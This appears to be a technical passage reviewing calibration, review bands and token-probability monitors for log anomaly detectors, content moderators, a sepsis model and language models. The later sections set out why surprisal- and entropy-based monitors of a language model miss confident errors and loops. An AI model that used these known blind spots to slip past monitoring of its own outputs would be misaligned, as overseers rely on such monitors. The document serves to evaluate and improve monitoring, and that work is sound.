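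The costs can set the review band as well as the cut. If a review costs $C_R$ and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_M} < p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_F}$$

With a review penalty of 0.1, the band runs from about 0.1% to 90%. The fault assigned a probability of 0.2% now reaches a person, but one assigned 0.05% still does not. The lower edge depends on very small fault probabilities being accurate, and checking them takes tens of thousands of labelled events.

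### Fixed cuts and retuned cuts

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ raises the fault probability from 0.2% to about 4.3%, above the cut, so the monitor now catches the fault but also raises an alarm for every normal event with the same score. The change saves 20,000 if the 10,000 events in the table contain 300 faults, but costs 8,000 if they contain only 20.

Moving the threshold to 9.1% undoes these effects, because scaling keeps the events in the same order. Calibration therefore changes decisions only if the threshold is set from costs rather than retuned on labelled data. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) describes both adjusting the threshold to minimise expected cost and recalibrating the probabilities. Retuning has to be repeated whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated probabilities the engineer can calculate the new threshold directly from the new costs.

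Neither approach helps if the detector gives the same score to events with different odds of a fault, an error known as grouping loss. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 events come from a worn pump and have a true fault probability of 2%, while the other 9,000 are never faults. A score of 0.2% for every event is perfectly calibrated across the whole group. Raising an alarm only for the worn pump's events would cost 980, compared with 1,980 for passing everything, but no threshold or other function of the score can pick out those events.

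### Confidence on error in supercomputer logs

*Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) measures how confident detectors are when they are wrong, using logs from four supercomputers. It tests five supervised detectors: the convolutional networks TextCNN and LightLog, the recurrent network LogRobust, and NeuralLog and GPT-2, which use pretrained language models. The results do not apply to likelihood detectors such as DeepLog.

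The logs come from Blue Gene/L (BGL), Spirit, Liberty and Thunderbird, and each contains 4.7 to 10 million messages. Between 0.49% and 32% of the records are anomalous, depending on the log. Li and colleagues split each log by time, trained on the first 70%, used the next 10% for validation and tested on the last 20%. Each detector judged windows of ten log entries.

Their measure, confidence on error (CoE), is the average confidence of the wrong verdicts:

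$$\text{CoE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} c_i$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of wrong verdicts and $c_i$ is the confidence of verdict $i$. With two verdicts and a 50% threshold, CoE lies between 0.5 and 1. In most experiments it was above 0.9. Lengthening the window from 5 entries to 30 lowered CoE from 0.98 to 0.90 but raised ECE from 0.13 to 0.17. Giving anomalies more weight in the training loss had a larger effect, lowering CoE from 0.996 to 0.718, while over- and undersampling had little effect. The most confident errors were missed anomalies, and false alarms tended to have lower confidence.

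CoE shows whether a review band could catch a detector's errors, but a high CoE does not by itself mean poor calibration. The detector in the second section that gave all 10,000 verdicts a confidence of 0.99 was perfectly calibrated, yet its CoE is 0.99 and a review band could not catch its errors.

CoE can also rise when a detector improves. Suppose a detector makes five errors at a confidence of 0.6 and five at 0.99, so its CoE is about 0.80. If a larger version corrects only the five errors made at 0.6, its CoE rises to 0.99 although it makes half as many mistakes. This might explain why, as Li and colleagues enlarged a simple network, its CoE rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 while its accuracy stayed above 99.9%. They take the rise as a sign that larger models are more overconfident, but the averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

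The next table gives CoE for all five detectors. Each cell lists the value without correction, after temperature scaling, and after LoRD, the correction Li and colleagues propose.

| Detector | BGL | Spirit | Liberty | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 0.977 / 0.976 / 0.540 | 0.890 / 0.862 / 0.556 | 0.979 / 0.972 / 0.506 | 0.852 / 0.884 / 0.561 |
| LogRobust | 0.987 / 0.973 / 0.577 | 0.957 / 0.936 / 0.506 | 0.937 / 0.930 / 0.502 | 0.926 / 0.929 / 0.619 |
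| LightLog | 0.829 / 0.983 / 0.702 | 0.959 / 0.983 / 0.514 | 0.959 / 0.960 / 0.505 | 0.656 / 0.973 / 0.500 |
| NeuralLog | 0.990 / 0.975 / 0.509 | 0.996 / 0.975 / 0.508 | 0.995 / 0.994 / 0.683 | 0.852 / 0.947 / 0.516 |
| GPT-2 | 0.998 / 0.992 / 0.566 | 0.936 / 1.000 / 0.500 | 1.000 / 0.993 / 0.590 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.534 |

Temperature scaling never lowered CoE by more than 0.03, and it raised CoE in 8 of the 20 cases. For GPT-2, CoE fell only from 0.998 to 0.992 on BGL and rose from 0.936 to 1.000 on Spirit. A validation set with too few errors may have pushed the fitted temperature below 1 on Spirit, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They evidently expected some validation sets to lack one kind of error, because their procedure includes a fallback for that case.

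The other corrections they tried included Platt scaling, beta calibration and averaging several detectors. None brought CoE below 0.70 in any of the 20 cases.

For LightLog and NeuralLog, the temperature-scaled values and their standard deviations on BGL and Spirit are identical to three decimals, which suggests a copying error. The LoRD values nearly match those the paper gives elsewhere for missed anomalies alone, so the table may leave out false alarms, although the formula for CoE includes them.

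### How LoRD lowers confidence

LoRD, short for Log Reconstruction and Distance, looks inside the detector for signs that a verdict is unreliable. It works in five steps:

1. Run the trained detector on labelled validation records. For each record, save the verdict and the hidden representation $h$, the list of numbers inside the network from which it computes the verdict. Separate the "normal" verdicts from the "anomalous" ones.
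2. For each of the two groups, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Use only records on which the detector was right.
3. For a new record, pass $h$ through the autoencoder for its verdict and measure the reconstruction error, $d = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. A large error means that $h$ differs from those of earlier correct verdicts.
4. Choose two limits on $d$ for each verdict, using the detector's validation errors. The engineer decides what share of the errors the upper range should catch and how many records it may flag.
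5. Adjust the confidence according to the range in which $d$ falls:

| Verdict | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Set to 1 | Unchanged | Pull towards 0.5 |
| Anomalous | Pull towards 1 | Unchanged | Set to just above 0.5 |

The pull is gradual. If $\Delta$ is the distance from the nearest limit, $s$ a scale and $q$ the target, then

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha q, \qquad \alpha = 1 - e^{-\Delta/s}$$

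The confidence of a "normal" verdict falls from 0.998 to 0.68 at a distance of $s$ beyond the limit and to 0.52 at $3s$.

LoRD gave the lowest CoE in nearly every case, but it assigns values near 0.5 by design, and a rule that set every confidence to 0.5 would have a perfect CoE. The better evidence is that LoRD lowered confidence on missed anomalies without lowering it on those the detector found. With LogRobust on Spirit, average confidence was 0.51 on missed anomalies and 1.00 on detected ones. Using separate autoencoders for the two verdicts is important to this result. When Li and colleagues used a single autoencoder with LogRobust on BGL, confidence on correctly detected anomalies fell from 0.99 to 0.56.

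The result is worse for correct "normal" verdicts, by far the largest group in most monitoring. Their average confidence with LogRobust on Spirit was 0.942. If LoRD left most of them at 1 and lowered the rest to 0.5, it lowered about 12% of normal records. In a system with ten events a second, a reviewer who checks every verdict below 90% would then get about 100,000 harmless records a day. The engineer can reduce this load by flagging fewer records, but would then miss more faults.

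LoRD's value of 0.5 is not a probability either. Suppose that 1% of the "normal" verdicts with a large reconstruction error are really faults. The right confidence is then 99%, and if a missed fault counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, passing these verdicts and raising an alarm have the same expected loss. A monitor that took 0.5 literally would treat each verdict as equally likely to be right or wrong. LoRD is better understood as a flag for review than as a calibration method in the usual sense, and Li and colleagues accept that it may worsen ECE, log loss or the Brier score.

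LoRD also leaves every verdict unchanged. A missed anomaly is still labeled "normal", so the correction helps only if a person or another system uses the confidence. LoRD does little to reduce confidence in false alarms. After correction, LogRobust's false alarms still had an average confidence of 0.90 on Spirit and 0.81 on Liberty. Li and colleagues designed LoRD to be conservative about lowering confidence in alarms because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

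LoRD needs examples of the detector's own errors to set its limits, and those limits become unstable when errors are scarce. An operator with a good detector and rare faults may have only a handful of labelled misses. New kinds of fault may also produce representations that look like those of correct verdicts, in which case LoRD would raise confidence in the wrong verdict to 1.

### Temperature scaling on content moderators

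*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is a larger test of what temperature scaling can do for verdicts. It used language models as content moderators, and each model decided whether to flag a text as harmful by choosing option A or B. As with LLaMA Guard, the model's confidence in its verdict was a token probability, in this case that of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two letters summed to one.

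The test used about 1,400 items from seven collections, half of them harmful. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. (The largest Qwen model ran at mixed numerical precision, so Hu treats its results as indicative.)

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
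| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Every model was overconfident, and temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The last two columns did not change, because each model flags an item when "harmful" is the more likely answer, and temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%. If costs set the threshold at 1% instead, scaling could change the decisions drastically. At a temperature of 9.0, Llama would flag any item whose original probability of harm was above about one in $10^{18}$.

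OLMo had a low average ECE before scaling, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Its ECE was much higher on harmful items (0.310) than on harmless ones (0.063), a difference that doesn't show in the average. Llama had the opposite problem because it flagged almost everything, so its ECE was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones.

To compare the models, Hu computes an expected cost per item:

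$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of harmful items, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. At the 1-to-99 costs used above, with 1% of items harmful, the cost per item is 0.63 for OLMo and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-32B. Hu recommends OLMo when at most 5% of items are harmful and the cost of a miss is no higher than that of a false alarm. But with equal costs and 5% of items harmful, the cost per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.05 for a moderator that never flags anything. The formula is more useful if the designer includes never flagging as an option in the comparison.

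Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms than the general models and were better calibrated on average, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses fell outside the task Google built it for. An operator would see few alarms and well-calibrated probabilities, but couldn't tell from either how many harmful items the model had missed.

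### Selective prediction

A review band works well if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct verdicts. It is a form of selective prediction, in which the machine keeps the confident verdicts and hands over the rest for review. Coverage is the share of verdicts the machine keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk too.

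The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the trade-off. For $N$ verdicts in order of confidence, it is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident verdicts. Lower is better. If a detector gives four verdicts and its one error has the lowest confidence, the AURC is 0.06. If the error has the highest confidence, the AURC is 0.52. Among 100 verdicts, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 7.5 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle, because it stays in the automated group however strict the confidence limit becomes.

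Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good ranking. Perfect calibration does guarantee that if the machine keeps only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8, at most 20% of them are wrong. But it does not determine how many verdicts meet that threshold, and a calibrated detector may be unable to pick out any errors, like the constant detector in the second section.

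They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state a confidence in words. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. A second also lost reward according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. The third, their own method, gained or lost more on an answer the higher its confidence ranked. On questions like those used in training, the results were:

| Reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
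|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The best-calibrated version was not the best at ranking. This is expected, since each version was trained on a different target, but it confirms that the best calibration and the best ranking don't always occur together in practice. The confidence here is a number the model generates as text, so the result is only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

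In a second experiment, the three versions answered medical examination questions, and Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which 75% of answers would be correct. The version trained only on correct answers reached at most 66.6%, because it gave many wrong answers its highest confidence. Temperature scaling compressed its confidence into the range from 0.38 to 0.62 but did not improve its best accuracy. On the test questions, the version trained on ranking reached 78.9% and the one trained on calibration reached 72.2%. These percentages come from about 38 and 18 of the 1,273 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. A system that kept only 3% of its decisions would also leave a reviewer to check the other 97%.

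The same problem remains after any correction that preserves the order of the scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real detectors with an ideal one that ranks every correct verdict above every wrong one, and finds that order-preserving calibration does not narrow the gap between them. Some corrections that change the order, including histogram binning and vector scaling, make the ranking worse. Narrowing the gap requires a score trained to separate easy cases from hard ones. LoRD attempts this by using the detector's hidden representation as well as its output.

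### Where token probabilities did find the errors

There is evidence that the probability of a verdict token can already rank errors reasonably well. In Hu's experiment, a reviewer who takes over the least confident items leaves a lower error rate among the rest:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
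| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

If a person reviewed a random half of the items, they would catch about half of the errors, and the error rate on the other half would not change. Reviewing the half on which the model is least confident catches 84% of the errors with Qwen2.5-32B but only 62% with OLMo, so most of the benefit with OLMo comes from the number of items checked.

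Hu also compared token probabilities with each model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, the stated confidence was better calibrated but the token probability ranked errors better. A designer who chose between them by ECE would therefore pick the stated confidence, which is the wrong choice for a review band because it ranks errors less well.

These results are encouraging for moderation but less so for machine monitoring. Half the test items were harmful, whereas machine faults are rare, and few control rooms can review half of all events. Even in the most confident half of its predictions, the best model was wrong about one item in 23.

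*LogicQA* (Kwon, Moon and colleagues, 2025) inspects factory products by giving a vision-language model a photograph of the product and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a box contains exactly two tangerines. It asks each question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. If that answer is "No" for any question, it marks the product as anomalous.

To check whether token probabilities indicate wrong answers, Kwon and colleagues ran the questions on 50 normal images from each product class, where every answer should be "Yes". The correct "Yes" answers mostly had high probabilities, while the probabilities of the wrong "No" answers varied widely in some classes. They conclude that token probability is a valid measure of an answer's reliability.

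The test supports much less than that. Every right answer in it was "Yes" and every wrong one was "No", so the results can't show whether the model was less confident when it was wrong or just less confident when it said "No". The test also contained no anomalous products, so it could not have produced the dangerous error, which is a confident "Yes" about a defective product.

The anomaly score that Kwon and colleagues build from these probabilities has a separate weakness. For an image marked as anomalous, the score is the median probability of the answers to all the questions. If the model answers "Yes" to four questions with a probability of 0.99 and "No" to one with 0.55, the score is 0.99, even though the only evidence of a defect is the uncertain "No". The system separated normal from anomalous products fairly well on a public benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.876. But the score depends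 on the verdict as well as the probabilities, so this result does not show how much the probabilities contributed.

### A risk score in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what happens when a risk score controls alarms at a large scale. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model's first version was a logistic regression that predicted the likelihood of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes the second as an ensemble of decision trees that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Neither version is a generative or sequence model. The clinician gets an alert to consider treatment only if the score rises above a limit.

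*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on the first version, which found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at the standard thresholds and that 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would have raised 33 correct alerts and about 242 false ones, and missed the other 67 patients. If a correct alert prevents all the harm from a case, the model is better than no alerts only when a missed case does more than about seven times the harm of a false alert. That may well be true for sepsis, but the calculation leaves out that false alerts also lead clinicians to ignore real ones.

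The second version ranks patients fairly well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the model raised many alerts, few of them real, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

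The second version's score is not an absolute probability, so a hospital cannot calculate the alert limit from the relative harm of false alerts and missed cases. Epic suggested a limit of 25 for initial evaluation, and each health system chooses its own after local tests. Rescaling the scores with a temperature would not change the alerts, because the hospital would move the limit to match. The model would have to rank patients better to reduce both misses and false alerts.

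## When a language model is monitored through its own token probabilities

The likelihood detectors described so far score records from outside systems, such as a server or a car. Developers can also use token probabilities to monitor a language model while it writes. This adds almost no computation, because the model already computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one. But the model is scoring its own text, so a surprising token no longer means that something unexpected happened in an outside system.

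### Surprisal in text the model wrote itself

In the simplest kind of text generation, the model draws each token at random from its own distribution $p_t$. The expected surprisal of the next token is then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x_{<t}] = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v) = H_t$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the distribution, so surprisal minus entropy averages zero at every step. This holds regardless of the text's content, whether it is a correct proof, an invented court case or gibberish, provided that the model drew the tokens from the same distribution used to score them.

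For machine logs, the average is zero only if the model has next-token calibration. A model is always calibrated in this sense on text it samples from its own distribution, even if it is very wrong about the world.

Averaging surprisal over a longer text does not help detect false statements. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the mean surprisal of a long generated text converges to the mean entropy of its token distributions, even though each token depends on the earlier ones. This holds whether the text is true or false. A lasting gap between the two values suggests that the text came from another source or that the sampling software has a fault.

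A single token can be more informative, but only to someone who already knows how reliable the model is. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, each one token long:

| | Right answer has probability 0.9 | Wrong answer has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Surprisal minus entropy if the right answer is drawn | −0.22 | +1.98 |
| Surprisal minus entropy if the wrong answer is drawn | +1.98 | −0.22 |
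| Average | 0 | 0 |

High surprisal indicates an error in the first column and a correct answer in the second. The monitor sees the same numbers in both.

### Other sampling settings and a second model

Most systems adjust the model's distribution before sampling from it. They lower the temperature or use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p and discards the rest. Both settings make likely tokens more common, so surprisal calculated from the raw probabilities tends to fall below the entropy. With two tokens at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, surprisal minus entropy averages zero under raw sampling, −0.13 nats per token at a temperature of 0.7, and −0.22 under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which discards the second token. If the model always chooses the most likely token, surprisal never exceeds entropy, so an alarm set to sound when it does will never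 sound. Calculating both quantities from the adjusted distribution restores the zero average.

When a second model scores the first model's output, the expected surprisal is the first model's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models disagree. The score can therefore expose errors that the first model makes with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a second model once over each finished answer and used its perplexity as the error score. On the MMLU exam questions, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In their selected results, the AUROC rose most, from 0.50 to 0.90, when Qwen2.5-7B scored the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size.

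On the general knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the probabilities of the model that answered often did as well as a second model's, or better. For Llama-3-8B's answers, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen's perplexity.

The second model must also make different mistakes, since two models with the same misconception will agree on it. A damaged copy of the first model is a poor substitute. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose weights are stored at different precisions. The answer entropy of the 8-bit copy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682. One measure of disagreement with a 3-bit copy scored 0.410, worse than chance, because the 3-bit copy was nearly random and disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers.

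### The confident loop

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase or paragraph until they reach the length limit. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, as with the repeated "Pressure sensor lost" message in the pump log. If each repeated token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the token's surprisal is 0.01 nats and the entropy is 0.06 nats. An alarm for low probability does not go off, and surprisal minus entropy stays close to zero.

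In the preprint *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) examine a monitor that adds up the differences between log-probability and entropy. It raises an alarm when the total leaves a band based on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum with zero average is likely to drift. They tested it on 100 constructed token streams of each kind, not on real text. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of the looping ones. One reason for the false alarms is that the inequality covers a single check, while the monitor checks repeatedly, giving the total many chances to leave the band.

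Their replacement looks for repetition directly. Its score for each token is

$$a_t = \min(1,\ 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t)$$

where $r_t$ measures how much of the recent text consists of repeated word sequences and $u_t$ measures sudden rises in entropy. A running total in the style of CUSUM then adds up the evidence that the score is above its normal level. This detector caught every constructed loop and raised no alarms on healthy streams. That confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about real text, because the researchers built the loops out of the repetition that the score measures.

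The new detector did less well on real text. Ettifouri and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 100 school mathematics problems. About 61% of the alarms were on failing outputs, and the detector caught 46% of the failing outputs. The false-alarm rate was about 20%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Only one output contained a severe loop, but 49% of the wrong answers ran out of tokens before finishing, compared with 6% of the right ones. A length limit would have caught many of these failures without using token probabilities.

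A later version combines six signals over windows of 64 tokens and, after an alarm, deletes the recent text and regenerates it. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 54.7% to 56.4%. On a harder set, accuracy was 16.6% with the monitor and 16.7% without it.

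### Warning before a loop begins

An alarm during a loop can limit the waste, but preventing the loop requires an earlier alarm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested how often monitors raise an alarm before a real loop starts. They gave 3,630 prompts to three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each prompt. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set ended in a loop, depending on the model.

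The onset of a loop is the first token of the passage that the model goes on to repeat. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that hit the length limit and marked the onsets. Human reviewers then read all 1,024 labelled responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, and of those they kept the marked onset in 74% to 92% and moved it in the rest. Only one reviewer read each response, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers.

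Because loops are confident, De Negri and colleagues inverted the usual alarm. If $\bar u$ is the mean entropy over the last few hundred tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1+\bar u}$$

which approaches 1 as the model becomes more certain. A second score replaces entropy with surprisal. They compared both with linear probes, which are supervised detectors that compute a score from the model's internal activations. A frozen probe leaves the model unchanged. An adapted probe also trains small add-ons in the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers.

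As in the risk-control monitor described earlier, they set every threshold from held-out data. They allowed at most 5% of healthy responses to raise an alarm. Each cell below gives the AUROC, the share of first alarms that came before the onset, and the median number of tokens from the onset to the first alarm, which is negative when the alarm came before the onset.

| Monitor | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
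|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 / 25% / +985 | 0.881 / 34% / +632 | 0.903 / 17% / +1,254 |
| Entropy | 0.997 / 11% / +536 | 0.966 / 12% / +964 | 0.993 / 8% / +496 |
| Surprisal | 0.996 / 13% / +400 | 0.969 / 10% / +945 | 0.992 / 5% / +347 |
| Frozen probe | 0.999 / 66% / −172 | 0.999 / 59% / −137 | 0.992 / 26% / +108 |
| Adapted probe | 0.998 / 72% / −232 | 0.995 / 58% / −182 | 0.995 / 39% / +44 |

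The two confidence scores were no better than chance at predicting a loop. They gave a warning in time for 5% to 13% of all loops, and random alarms did so for 6% to 10%. The scores look worse than random alarms because the percentages exclude loops that raised no alarm, and random alarms reached only about a third of loops.

De Negri and colleagues also tried four rules based on the length or repetitiveness of the text. None of the six untrained monitors warned much more often than random alarms at this false-alarm rate. When they allowed alarms on 10% of healthy responses, 53% of one repetition rule's first alarms on Llama came before the onset, compared with 37% for random alarms. The confidence scores remained below the random level.

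This result partly follows from the definition of the onset. During the first pass through a passage, nothing has repeated yet, so a score that responds to repetition has little to detect. The confidence scores were much better at detecting loops already under way, catching 84% to 100% of them. On Apertus, the typical loop ran for 3,276 tokens before it hit the limit, so an alarm after 536 tokens would still have avoided most of the wasted tokens.

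Probes gave real warnings on two of the three models, with reservations. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have partly measured length. On two kinds of prompt not used in training, the frozen probe's share of early alarms fell to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Loops are also rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. In 1,000 Apertus responses, the frozen probe would catch all 32 loops but raise about 54 false alarms, so only 37% of its alarms would be real.

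### Why a high AUROC hides a late alarm

In this study, the AUROC compares responses by their highest token score, wherever in the response it occurs. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, but it never gave advance warning because the loop was over by then. Even random alarms had an AUROC of about 0.89, because responses that loop are the longest and give a random alarm more chances to sound.

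De Negri and colleagues showed the same thing by rearranging the scores of an adapted probe on Apertus. With false alarms limited to 1%, the probe raised 43% of its first alarms before the onset. Keeping only the highest score in each response reduced this share to 2%, while shuffling the scores within each response instead increased it to 96%. The AUROC was the same in all three cases.

The problem also affects other kinds of models. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues (2024), in which the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions but 0.47 over those made before clinicians suspected sepsis. Part of its apparent performance may have come from the tests and treatments that clinicians had already ordered.

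### Where entropy does help

Entropy is more useful for detecting factual errors. If a model has learned little about a question, it may spread its probability over several names or dates, which raises the entropy. The alarm must then trigger on high entropy, rather than on low entropy as it does for loops.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, built a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Their Calibrated Entropy Score collects the entropies of all tokens in a set of correct answers and uses them as a reference. If $\hat F_0(h)$ is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most $h$, the score of a new answer is

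$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean entropy of its tokens and $h_{\max}$ the highest. If the mean exceeds 60% of the reference tokens and the maximum exceeds 98%, the score is 0.77. Using the maximum keeps one doubtful name from disappearing among many predictable words.

They tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, judged which answers were false. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models, beside the score that uses mean entropy alone:

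| Questions | Llama-3-8B, CES | Llama-3-8B, mean entropy | GPT-4o-mini, CES | GPT-4o-mini, mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.698 | 0.690 |
| Conversations (CoQA) | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.601 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Search queries (NQ-Open) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
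| Reading (SQuAD) | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| Word problems (SVAMP) | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.622 |

Every figure is above 0.5, so entropy carries information about factual errors. The new score beat mean entropy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but never by more than about 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Over all 80 combinations, the new score was statistically tied with several methods that need multiple answers to each question and far more computation.

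An AUROC of this size is too low for most alarms. If the scores of true and false answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 18% of the false answers. The reported figures may also be slightly too high, because Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to test the detector.

The standard version needs labelled calibration data because someone has to decide which answers belong in the reference. A version that pools all answers, true and false, needs no labels for the reference and did about as well. An operator who wants to know the false-alarm rate still needs a labelled set of true answers to fit the threshold. A limit of 0.95 does not mean that 5% of true answers exceed it, because the reference is for single tokens and the score is for whole answers.

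### Errors made without uncertainty

Entropy can show that a model's probability is spread over several answers, but not that a confident answer is wrong. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that a confident hallucination, such as one learned from an error in the training data, has the same entropy pattern as a true statement. Post-training often makes models overconfident, so it may make such cases more common.

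Some of these errors occur even when the model can give the right answer in another context. *HACK* (2025) finds that 9% to 43% of such hallucinations occur with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Correct answers were more certain overall, but no threshold separated them cleanly from the hallucinations. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples with high answer probability and low semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Sampling more answers would not expose these errors, because the model would mostly repeat them.

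Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make entropy a weaker signal of error. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model writes "I don't know" with low entropy, just as it writes a fact it has learned well. Low entropy can therefore accompany a correct answer, a refusal, a confident falsehood or a loop. For questions about citations, the usual relation between entropy and error reversed, and the paper recommends looking up the reference instead. Neither this check nor a separate content moderator depends on the model's token probabilities.
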